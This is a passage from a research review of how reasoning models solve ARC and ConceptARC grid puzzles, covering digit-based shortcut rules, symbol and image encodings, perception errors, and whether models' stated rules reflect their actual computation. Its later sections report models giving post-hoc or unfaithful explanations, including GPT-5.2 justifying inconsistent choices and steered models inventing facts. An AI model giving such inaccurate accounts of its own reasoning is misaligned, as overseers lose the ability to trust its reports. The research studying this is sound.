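Unintended rules were almost as common when models saw coloured images instead of digits, falling on average from 30% to 27% of the rules that fit. This suggests that digits were not the main source of these rules. Stacked shapes again had the highest share, at 62.5%, followed by same and different at 47.8% and cleaning up at 40%.

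The published percentages also give a share for each model at medium effort with Python. o3's share went from 33% with text to 32% with images, Claude's from 20% to 17%, and Gemini's from 32% to 19%, so digits may matter more for Gemini than for the other two. The comparison is imperfect because a model can turn an image back into digits with Python, and a rule based on a misread image can look like a shortcut. The models also found far fewer fitting rules with images, and those were probably on the easier tasks. Still, the figures suggest that removing the digits would leave most unintended rules in place, at least for o3 and Claude.

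### Words for objects and words for cells

The models' bias toward cells over objects also appears in their vocabulary. Beger and colleagues compared 2,456 human rules with 914 rules from the three models, all written for correct grids. They reduced words to their basic forms, so that "filled" and "fills" both became "fill", and then counted how many rules contained at least one word from a given list. People more often named objects and shapes, while models more often named cells, rows and values.

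People used object words more than models did in intended, unintended and incorrect rules alike. The models used notably fewer object words in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, but people did not. People apparently still thought about objects when they missed the designer's concept, though this finding is based on only 122 unintended human rules.

The team also made a list of words for each of the 16 concepts. For 13 of them, people used the listed words more often than models did, in some cases by a small margin. Beger and colleagues call these results preliminary because the choice of words was subjective. Some lists are very broad. For example, "in" counts towards inside and outside, and "most" counts towards order.

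Vocabulary is also an unreliable guide to the idea behind a rule. In the task about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini used the word "shapes" in its unintended rule but sorted them by size and colour digit. In the task about the middle colour, o3 stated the intended rule in programming terms, as returning the "middle element of the 1-D input list". Part of the difference in vocabulary between models and people may be because the models worked from digits and people from coloured squares. The word counts fit the finding that models think less in terms of objects, but they would be weak evidence without the hand-sorted rules.

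### Replacing the digits with symbols

After seeing so many digit rules, Beger and colleagues tested how much a newer model depended on digits. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at medium effort, the public evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in two versions. One used the usual digits, and the other replaced each digit with a punctuation mark or similar symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. The prompt was the same, and the symbol version contained all the information needed to solve the tasks.

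| Test set and run | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

Repeating a run with the same encoding changed the score by less than four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop on ARC-AGI-1. The drop on ARC-AGI-2 was smaller in points, but it was between a quarter and two-fifths of the original score.

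Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to grids written in digits, so their scores overstate how well they would do with another encoding. They say the models may also be using numerical shortcuts. The test supports the claim that the usual scores depend on the encoding, but it doesn't identify the cause. The dependence is also limited, since GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score without any digits.

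GPT-5.2 lost 17% to 18% of its ARC-AGI-1 score, and rules based on the order of digits probably explain only part of that loss. On ConceptARC, about 21% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended rule, and only some of those rules used digits. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but to explain the whole loss, digit rules would have to be much more common in GPT-5.2's answers than they seem to have been in o3's.

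### Evidence that models know ARC's colour codes

A model might also do better with digits because it has learned which colour each digit stands for in ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* presents evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think has learned these pairings. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC or any colours, yet the model's reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC's software uses those colours for 3 and 6. Someone who knew ARC's ten colours but not their codes would guess both correctly only one time in 90.

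ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that Gemini 3's training data contained a lot of ARC material. In *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, ARC Prize (2025) said it believed that models' familiarity with ARC was helping them solve the tasks, but it did not know by how much, or whether developers had trained on such material deliberately. When it tested the public version of o3, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had not trained that version directly on ARC, but that its training data probably included some of the tasks anyway because they are public.

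Knowing the colour codes is different from using a digit rule. A model that reads 3 as green is closer to seeing what a person sees, and it may be less likely to treat 3 as smaller than 6. The knowledge could therefore raise scores without leading to unintended rules. But the scores would then partly reflect practice with ARC, which Chollet wanted to minimise. Replacing digits with symbols removes both the learned colours and the numerical order, so GPT-5.2's drop could come from either.

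### Other explanations and how to separate them

The symbols could also have made the grids harder to read. The software that splits text into tokens may group punctuation marks differently from digits. If it joins two neighbouring symbols into one token, the model has to work out where one cell ends and the next begins.

Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, found that layout can affect how models perceive a grid even when the digits stay the same. They asked models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe grids from five ARC-AGI-2 tasks in nine text and image formats. When one grid had spaces between its digits, the model located all five isolated cells. When each row of the same grid was an unbroken string, it placed one of them a column to the right of its true position. Five tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but an error of one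 column is enough to make a whole answer wrong.

Another possible explanation is a lack of practice with symbols. *Semantic Deception* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models do better on more probable inputs, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. Grids of digits are surely more common in training data than grids of question marks and ampersands. Many of the symbols also have meanings in programming languages, which might interfere. In that case, GPT-5.2 could have understood the puzzles just as well but made more slips while reading and writing them.

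Two further tests would help to separate these explanations. One would keep the digits but shuffle which colour each stands for, using a single shuffle for all the grids in a task. The other would keep the symbols but make sure that each one is a separate token. The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation for the drop | Digits shuffled | One token per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows ARC's colour codes | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays low |
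| The model uses the order of the digits | Answers change from one shuffle to the next | Accuracy stays low |
| The symbols form awkward tokens | Little change | Accuracy recovers |
| The model has had little practice with symbols | Little change | Accuracy stays low |

For digit rules, individual answers would be more informative than the average score after a shuffle. A shuffle destroys some coincidences between digits and positions but creates others, so the average might barely move. The intended rule should give the same grid under every shuffle once the experimenter translates the digits back into colours. If a model's answer to one task keeps changing with the order of the digits, the digits are affecting its rule. Each shuffle would need several runs, because models' answers vary even when the input is the same.

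Shuffling could not show whether the model lacks practice with symbols in general or only with ARC puzzles written in symbols. To find out, researchers could give the model simple tasks, such as copying a grid or reading out one column. If symbols caused errors there too, the problem would be in reading and writing the grid and would have little to do with abstraction.

The colour shuffle has to cover the whole task because the rule sometimes depends on particular colours. *TraceViT* (2026), a study that recoloured examples to vary its training data, describes a grey line that serves as an axis and a key that assigns a shape to each colour. Of 500 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, 80 allowed no recolouring, and 324 had at least one colour that had to stay fixed. Recolouring a single example of such a task can break its rule. Applying the same shuffle to every demonstration and test grid keeps the puzzle consistent,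 although the rule may then involve different colours.

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on many examples of the same transformations. Accuracy fell sharply when the test grids were a different size from the training grids, even though the rule was the same. Their programs can also vary colours, but they left separate tests of such changes for later. The models were far smaller than GPT-5.2 and were trained specially for these tasks, but the results are a reminder that a model can depend on features of the text other than the digits, such as its length.

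Designers can also make digit rules impossible. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) built small networks that treat all colours alike, so swapping the colours in a puzzle swaps them in the same way in the network's solution. Earlier networks of this type had to learn this from many recoloured copies of each puzzle. The new networks have only two million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and performed competitively on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A network can therefore solve some ARC tasks without access to any order among the colours. It could still judge cells by their neighbours or mistake the least dense shape for the one at the bottom, since neither rule depends on how the colours are written.

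## Stating the intended rule and drawing the wrong grid

When the puzzles came as text, models often drew the right grid while stating a rule the designers had not intended. When the same puzzles came as pictures, the models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid.

Beger and colleagues gave the models all 480 ConceptARC test cases as images, with the demonstrations in one image and the test grid in another. The models had to write their output grids in digits, which meant turning colours into numbers as well as solving the puzzle. People also worked from images, but they drew their answers in an editing tool.

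The table covers medium effort with Python. Its counts follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Right grids | Intended rules | Intended rule but wrong grid | Right grid without intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 140 (29.2%) | 192 (40.0%) | 94 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 (6.9%) | 69 (14.4%) | 50 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 (5.8%) | 113 (23.5%) | 91 | 6 |

For example, o3 stated the intended rule with 70.0% of its right grids and 27.6% of its wrong ones. Right grids were 29.2% of its answers and wrong ones 70.8%, so the total share of intended rules is

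(0.292 × 0.700) + (0.708 × 0.276) ≈ 0.400

To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the team used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where a model got either the rule or the grid right, but not both. o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid in 94 cases, and drew the right grid without stating the intended rule in 42. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 times, and the same is true for Claude and Gemini. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 6.2 to 15.5 percentage points for o3, 4.3 to 10.7 for Claude and 14.0 to 21.4 for Gemini. These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the three test grids of each task share the same demonstrations and are not fully independent.

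Images also made the intended rule harder to find. The number of intended rules stated fell from 275 with text to 192 with images for o3, from 276 to 69 for Claude, and from 221 to 113 for Gemini. But the number of correct grids fell much further. Gemini lost nine-tenths of its correct grids and only about half of its intended rules, so the drop in its score greatly exaggerates how much worse it understood the puzzles. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was correct 96% of the time with text and 51% with images. For Claude the figure fell from 77% to 28%, and for Gemini from 95% to 19%.

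### Where the answers go wrong

To answer a puzzle shown as a picture, a model has to do roughly the following:

1. Work out how many rows and columns each grid has.
2. Locate the objects.
3. Match each colour to its digit.
4. Infer the rule from the demonstrations.
5. Apply the rule to the test grid.
6. Write out every cell in the right order.

A rough reading of the demonstrations is often enough for step 4. A model can work out that the top and bottom objects disappear without knowing whether the grid is 11 or 12 cells wide, but it needs the exact width to draw the right output.

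Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49.1% of o3's image answers, 59.7% of Claude's and 77.3% of Gemini's. They counted an error as visual when a failure of perception seemed to explain, at least in part, why a grid was wrong or did not match the model's stated rule. Common examples were wrong grid dimensions, objects slightly out of place and colours matched to the wrong digits. The team inferred these causes from the finished answers, so some errors could have other explanations. An object one cell out of place, for example, might come from misreading the picture or from a slip in applying the rule.

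A small share of the image answers were not proper grids, usually because their rows had different lengths or contained something other than digits. These are failures at step 6, and the visual error percentages exclude them. A few answers described the output grid in words, and the team counted them as wrong. The prompt may have partly caused this, since it allowed models to describe the grid "through natural language" using the colour codes.

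### Why Python helps with pictures

A program can measure an image exactly. It can find where the colour changes, work out the size of a cell, count the rows and columns, and look up the colour at the centre of each cell. Beger and colleagues report that models with Python often used computer vision libraries to make up for their trouble with grid size. The published percentages for o3 show how much this changed:

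| o3's setting, with images | Right grids | Intended rules | Share of intended rules with a right grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 32 (6.7%) | 152 | 17% |
| Medium effort | 27 (5.6%) | 146 | 10% |
| Low effort with Python | 87 (18.1%) | 181 | 38% |
| Medium effort with Python | 140 (29.2%) | 192 | 51% |

At medium effort, o3 produced five times as many correct grids with Python as without it, but stated the intended rule only about a third more often. Most of Python's benefit therefore came from something other than helping o3 find the rule. Python could have helped o3 read the input grids or write the output grids. It more likely helped with reading, because it did not improve o3's accuracy when the puzzles were given as text, where o3 gets every input cell exactly but still has to write the same output.

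Without Python, more effort did not improve o3's accuracy. If a model has misjudged the size of a grid, further reasoning in words probably builds on the mistake. With Python, more effort raised o3's accuracy by 11 points, and the team observed that, when given images, models spent most of the extra effort running more code. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also gained more from effort when it had Python, rising from 6.7% to 25.0%, compared with 3.8% to 8.1% without it.

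However, access to Python alone was not enough for the models to match the 73% that people scored. Claude and Gemini each gained less than two points from it, and even o3 scored far lower than people did.

### Copying a picture when there is no rule to find

If reading and writing grids are the main obstacles, models should fail even when there is nothing to infer. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models a square grid of coloured cells and a key giving a number for each colour. The models only had to write out the numbers.

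When the grids had three colours, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of six-by-six grids perfectly but none of the nine-by-nine ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash copied 97.3% of the nine-by-nine grids perfectly, 69.7% of the 12-by-12 grids and none of the 20-by-20 ones. At 12 by 12 it got 99.2% of individual cells right, or about one mistake per grid on average. Because ARC fails a grid for a single wrong cell, the model would fail about three in ten grids of that size even if it inferred every rule correctly. ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30.

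Zhang and colleagues also looked for where the information was lost. In two open models, they trained a small network to read the grid directly from the output of the vision encoder, the part that converts an image into numbers for the language model. The network recovered every cell of 32-by-32 grids. But when one of the two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, had to write the answer itself, it was already close to guessing on 12-by-12 grids. So the detail was present in the encoder's output but missing from the written answer. The experiment used small open models, and the larger commercial ones may fail for other reasons.

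Cells without a distinctive shape seem especially hard for models to read. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) gave models images of 15-by-15 grids drawn with either text symbols or plain filled squares. With symbols, Claude Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 transcribed about 91% of the cells correctly, and Gemini 3 Thinking 84%. With squares, all three fell to between 60% and 73%. Between 11% and 42% of the cells in each grid were filled, so leaving every grid blank would have scored at least 58%. There were only 15 grids, but the difference was large for every model.

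Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a vision network on ARC data alone to turn an input picture directly into an output picture. After further training on each new task's demonstrations, it scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, close to average human performance, which suggests that the difficulty is not inherent in pictures. The network doesn't have to convert pictures into rows of digits, but it also doesn't state a rule, so nobody can sort its answers by rule as Beger and colleagues did.

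### Wrong grids with the intended rule in text

Models given the puzzles as text don't have to interpret an image, but they still sometimes state the intended rule and draw the wrong grid. With Python, Claude did this 64 times, which was 29.6% of its wrong grids, while o3 and Gemini each did it 11 times. Bad formatting explains at most 20 of Claude's 64 cases, because accepting other formats would add only 20 correct grids to its total. In at least 44 cases, Claude stated the intended rule but got the contents or size of the grid wrong.

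Long outputs give a model more chances to make a mistake. Like o3, Gemini and Claude did much better on counting tasks, which need only a short answer, than on cleanup tasks, although people found cleanup easier. With text and Python, Gemini scored 87% on counting and 23% on cleanup, while Claude scored 77% and 47%. Beger and colleagues take this as a strong sign that models have trouble producing complex grids.

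Output size is probably only part of the reason, though. Cleanup tasks also had one of the highest shares of unintended rules, so models often failed to find the intended rule. And when the puzzles were given as images, cleanup tasks had the fourth-highest accuracy of the 16 concepts, which would be surprising if copying a large grid were the main difficulty.

In December 2024, just after OpenAI announced o3, anokas had already raised the problem of grid size in a blog post, *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. In several of the public ARC tasks that o3 failed, anokas found that it clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. Language models did worse as the grids got larger, whereas people's success hardly depended on size. In text, two vertically adjacent cells can be 60 tokens apart, so a model has to piece together shapes that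 a person sees at a glance.

Larger tasks might have harder rules, so anokas also enlarged some tasks by doubling every row and column. OpenAI's o1-mini had solved 39 of these tasks at their normal size, but it solved only eight of the enlarged versions. Some of that drop would have occurred anyway, because models' answers vary. When o1-mini retried 57 tasks it had solved in an earlier test, it failed about a third and solved these 39 again. But it failed about four-fifths of the 39 when they were enlarged. The experiment shows that size matters, but not whether the larger grids stopped o1-mini from finding the rule or only from carrying it out.

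### Separating perception from inference

Researchers noticed models stating correct rules but giving wrong answers as soon as models could take images. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on 48 very simple ConceptARC tasks. It solved 25% of them from images, while GPT-4 solved 69% from text. GPT-4V so often failed to convert grids into digits that the researchers let it describe its answer in words. It sometimes gave the right rule and then described the wrong grid, and sometimes described the right grid after giving a wrong rule. The study scored only the grids and did not count either kind of mismatch.

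Later studies tried to measure the stages separately. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had a model describe each image in words without seeing the others. The model then attempted the puzzle with these descriptions added. Since each description covered a single image, it could not reveal a pattern linking several images. On Mini-ARC, a version of ARC with smaller grids, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 8% to 20%.

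The researchers also read the model's reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC tasks and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

| Earliest mistake | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the demonstrations | 38 | 22 |
| Inferring the rule | 4 | 9 |
| Perceiving the test grid | 1 | 2 |
| Applying the rule | 1 | 4 |
| No mistake | 6 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. Their counting method is tilted toward that conclusion, because when a model misreads a demonstration, we can't tell whether it could have inferred the rule. In the second column, for instance, descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but the model solved only seven more tasks, and failures of inference or application rose from five to 13. GPT-4o is also an old model without extended reasoning. The results support the view that most failures begin with misreading,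 but they do not show that the model would reason well if it read the puzzles correctly.

In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) used 400 ARC tasks to test finding a rule separately from applying it. To test rule-finding, they showed the model the demonstrations as either text or images, asked for a rule, and had the model apply it using text. They then took the rules found from images and had the model apply them with the grids shown as either text or images.

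| Model | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Models scored 7 to 21 points lower when they applied the rule from images instead of text, which is consistent with the many cases in the ConceptARC study where models stated the correct rule but drew the wrong grid. Images did seem to help models find the rule, by 3 to 3.5 points. A gain this small could be chance for any one model, but it appeared in all three. In one case, GPT-4o inferred from text that the rule was to select the most frequent number, but from images it correctly inferred that the rule was to keep the large connected blocks of colour.

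That gain does not necessarily contradict the drop in intended rules that Beger and colleagues found with images, because the studies measured different things. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model saw the demonstrations again as text when it applied the rule, so it could correct a vague or slightly wrong rule before drawing the grid. Beger and colleagues' models had to rely on the images throughout, and the team judged the rules as written.

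Puzzles with no output grid can also help separate the steps. A Bongard problem shows six drawings that share a concept and six that do not, and the solver must say what distinguishes them. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) told models the correct rule and asked them to sort drawings into the two groups. Even with the rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right only 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 77.5%, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to find the rules themselves, Claude found 44 out of 99 and GPT-4o 24, against a human average of 47. The models differed much more at finding rules than at applying them, so perception cannot explain all of the difference between them.

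### Newer models

Models released since the ConceptARC study read grids much better. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested several on Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto targets. They gave the models every board both as an image and as text, and asked for the row and column of a marked cell. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 was right on 89.7% of the images and 99.2% of the text boards, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 97.0% and 100%. When these models solved whole levels a few moves at a time, they did about as well from images as from text. GPT-6.1 solved 81.3% of levels from images and 85.3% from text, while Gemini did slightly better from images than from text. An ARC-style task is harder in one respect, because the model has to write out every cell of a grid without a mistake.

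Smaller open models still have trouble counting rows and columns. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking located the marked cell on 83.3% of text boards but only 23.3% of images. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the image raised its accuracy on images to 75.4%. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the vision part of the model to read boards. Its success rate on Sokoban from images rose from 5.8% to 20.4%, and its success rate on a maze game it had not trained on rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. This is stronger evidence than sorting errors by hand, because the researchers changed the model's perception and its solving improved. The same training did not help a model that could not apply the game's rules even from text.

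Models also do better with text than with images in some other settings. *TwinICL* (2026) tests six models on tasks they had to learn from examples, using equivalent text and image versions of each task. Every model scored higher on average with text, and with 16 examples, text's lead on transformation tasks ranged from 13 to 41 points.

The most relevant results for ARC itself come from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), which describes a system that makes many attempts at each task with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On 130 of the harder test grids, image attempts solved 17 that every text attempt missed, and text attempts solved 13 that every image attempt missed. Images had a slight advantage because each grid got ten image attempts and only eight text attempts, and the image prompts may also have included the digits. Still, these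 results are hard to reconcile with a large deficit for images like the one in the ConceptARC study.

Land scored only the grids, so the results don't show how many of the failed image attempts had found the right rule. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones in early trials, possibly because exact pictures led the models to go through the grid cell by cell. On one task, whose rule resembles enlarging a small region with a magnifying glass, 7 of the 10 image attempts were right, compared with 1 of the 8 text attempts and none of the 11 attempts that wrote a program.

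## Whether the stated rule is the rule the model applied

Most evidence so far about which rules models find comes from the models' own descriptions of their methods, which can be wrong even when the answers are right. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But inside the model, one set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95.

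A model might answer a grid puzzle without using the rule it states, and write the rule afterwards to fit its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes written reasoning that is part of the model's computation from reasoning that rationalises the answer afterwards.

The models in the ConceptARC study could have settled on a grid before putting any rule into words. They had to write the rule before the grid, but they reasoned at length before writing either, so the order of their answers doesn't show that they derived the grid from the rule.

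### Comparing the rule with the grid

Beger and colleagues measured rule-grid alignment, the share of answers in which the stated rule describes the grid the model produced. One team member judged each answer from the medium-effort runs with Python, and the team discussed unclear cases until everyone agreed. They left out answers with an unclear rule or a missing or badly formatted grid.

| Model | Alignment with text | Alignment with images |
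|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 93.6% |

The team concludes that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. The figures make it unlikely that models often state a rule that has nothing to do with the grid. But many of the matches were guaranteed, because a correct grid and the intended rule match whatever method the model used. o3 produced both on 264 of the 480 test cases with text. Excluding those cases leaves about nine mismatches among some 213 answers, so o3's alignment is still about 96%. The same calculation gives about 90% for Gemini and 86% for Claude.

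The team also seems to have been lenient about what counted as a match. With images, o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid 94 times, yet an alignment of 97.4% allows at most 12 mismatches. Apart from any badly formatted grids, the team must have accepted most of those 94 as matches despite mistakes in size, position or colour. This makes sense if the aim is to identify the rule. For example, if the top and bottom objects are gone but the grid is a column too narrow, the model was probably trying to remove those objects. But a looser standard is easier to meet, so a match is weaker evidence.

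### Why wrong grids are better evidence

Even an exact match doesn't show which rule the model applied when two rules give the same grid. On the row 2 6 9, a model could take the second smallest number, state that it took the middle cell, and still pass the alignment check.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows the same problem in an experiment on grammar. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both turn "The cat can swim" into "Can the cat swim?", but they give different results for "The cat that can swim will jump". The first produces "Can the cat that swim will jump?" and the second "Will the cat that can swim jump?" All 79 models were perfectly accurate on sentences of the kind they had trained on,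 so those answers did not show which rule each had learned. On sentences that separated the rules, the models fell into two groups, one for each rule.

A wrong grid can be more informative. With text, o3 paired a wrong grid with a correct-unintended rule 61 times. Since the whole run had only about nine mismatches, at least 52 of those grids must have matched the stated rule, again leaving aside any with bad formatting. If o3 had been using the intended rule, its wrong grids would not match the unintended rule so often.

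o3 might still have reached the wrong grid some other way and made up a rule to suit it. But that rule would have had to fit all the demonstrations as well as the wrong grid, and a model that can find such a rule afterwards could probably have found it beforehand. In most of these 61 cases, then, o3 probably did use the rule it stated or one very close to it. The evidence is weaker for the 76 right grids that came with correct-unintended rules, because the intended rule would have produced the same grids.

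Some correct grids came with rules that failed on a demonstration. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes "silent error corrections", in which a model fixes a mistake internally but leaves it in the written reasoning. This may explain some of o3's 23 correct grids with incorrect rules. But an incorrect rule can also work on the test grid by chance, as o3's rule to delete every region at the edge did, so o3 may have applied the rules it stated in these cases.

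### Other research on models' explanations

How closely a model's written reasoning reflects its computation seems to depend on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small language models questions with two possible answers. They tried to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity just before it began its written reasoning. They scored these predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two answers. The AUC was above 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning also improved accuracy most.

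The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer. The models often switched to it, and sometimes invented facts to support it. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. When the researchers tried this on a reasoning model, its answers rarely changed.

Grid puzzles are probably closer to logical deduction than to questions about sport, because a model can rarely work out a rule and a whole grid in one step. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites evidence that answers depend more on the written reasoning when problems need more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. This suggests that o3, Claude and Gemini did use their reasoning to solve the puzzles. But in the ConceptARC study, the models stated their rules briefly after that reasoning, and a short statement can misdescribe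 the reasoning even when the reasoning was faithful.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", and had it learn from examples which ones belonged to an invented category. Some of the hidden rules depended on relations between objects, such as having the same shape as a yellow object. When GPT-4 also had to state its rule, its answers for these relational categories agreed with the stated rule 95.5% of the time. Loo and colleagues conclude that the simplest explanation is that the rule and the answers came from a common internal source.

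GPT-4's final rule did not match the intended one for any of the relational categories. In one category, an object belonged if it had the same colour as all other objects of its shape. GPT-4's rule instead listed anything blue, any triangle, green circles and yellow rectangles. A stated rule can therefore describe a model's behaviour well but miss the designer's concept. Beger and colleagues interpret the unintended rules in their own study this way.

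Having to state a rule may also change how a model solves a task. GPT-4's accuracy on the relational categories was 73.7% when it only sorted objects and 68.7% when it also had to state a rule. Beger and colleagues always asked for a rule, so their results may not fully reflect how the same models solve ordinary ARC tests, which ask only for a grid.

### Using explanations to predict new answers

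A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a second model the first model's answer to one question and had it predict the answer to a similar question. The second model made one prediction with the first model's explanation and one without it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

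gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is a third, because it removes a third of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider can't work out from the answer.

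Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, however, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Its first answer matched its explanation, so a check like rule-grid alignment on that answer alone would have missed the inconsistency.

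These were two-way choices on subjects such as medical records and incomes, so the percentages may not apply to grid puzzles. Each ConceptARC task has three test grids, so researchers could check whether the rule a model states for one grid predicts its answers to the other two. They would have to account for models often stating a different rule on each run, even for the same grid.

A rule can also leave out part of the method without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers sometimes mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones, and that an explanation is detailed enough if an observer can use it to reproduce the model's answer. By that standard, "remove the top and bottom objects" is detailed enough, even though it leaves out how the model finds the objects. The model might do that by checking which cells touch, so even an accurate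 statement of the intended rule doesn't show that it perceives objects as a person does.

### Working back from a wrong grid

LeGris and colleagues take a program for the intended rule, called the reference program, and look for small edits that make it reproduce a solver's wrong grid. This method does not rely on what solvers say about themselves. People had already written reference programs for ARC-AGI-1's 400 training tasks, and Google's Gemini wrote them for most of the 400 evaluation tasks. Gemini also proposed 15 sets of edits for each wrong grid, with five sets limited to two changed lines, five to four and five to eight. The researchers deleted any lines that no longer affected the result. For grids of ten or more cells, they accepted programs whose output differed from the wrong grid in up to two cells.

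The data contained 6,261 different wrong grids from 1,387 people, and 4,166 from Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These counts exclude blank grids, copies of the input and grids within two cells of the right answer.

Gemini's edits reproduced about half of the human errors, or 42.7% if only exact copies of the wrong grid count. The researchers also tried every possible change to a single line of the training programs, more than 16 million in all, but these reproduced only 25.8% of the human errors on those tasks.

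A program that reproduces a person's error may not be the one the person followed. For the errors the procedure could reproduce, the median number of programs that worked was two. The researchers also tested the procedure on 148 errors they had created by making known changes to programs. When it could make up to three edits, it reproduced all but one of these errors but recovered the actual change in only about two-thirds of cases.

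In one of their examples, the solver should expand single cells into three-by-three squares of a new colour but leaves the middle cell of one square in its old colour. The solver might have recoloured only the background cells around that cell, or might have skipped the step that fills in the square. Both mistakes produce the same grid, so working back from answers is ambiguous in the same way as checking a stated rule against a grid.

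### Simpler rules behind the errors

The programs that reproduced human errors tended to be shorter than the reference programs. Some shortening was inevitable, because the edits could replace lines but not add any, and the procedure deleted lines that no longer mattered. To measure this effect, LeGris and colleagues created control programs by running the same procedure with the correct grid as the target. On the training tasks, the error programs were 19.1% shorter than the reference programs on average, compared with 5.2% for the controls. On the evaluation tasks, the figures were 24.3% and 2.7%.

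The difference can be large. In one task, the solver has to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and pick the one that fits the coloured cells around it. Two common wrong answers come from programs that always apply the same flip or rotation, which would make 14 lines of the reference program unnecessary.

LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often settle for a simple rule that seems good enough, which would also explain why some people's rules fit only part of the demonstrations. The control may not remove all of the bias towards short programs, because the reference program already draws the right grid and needs no real change. To reproduce a wrong grid, the program has to change, and dropping a step is among the easiest ways to get a different result. The method would also tend to miss people who made the rule too complicated.

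The models' errors show the same pattern. The next table covers the reproduced errors on the training tasks, including up to three attempts by each person. "Extra shortening" is the difference between error programs and controls, in percentage points.

| Solver | Accuracy | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening | Fit some demonstrations | Fit all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
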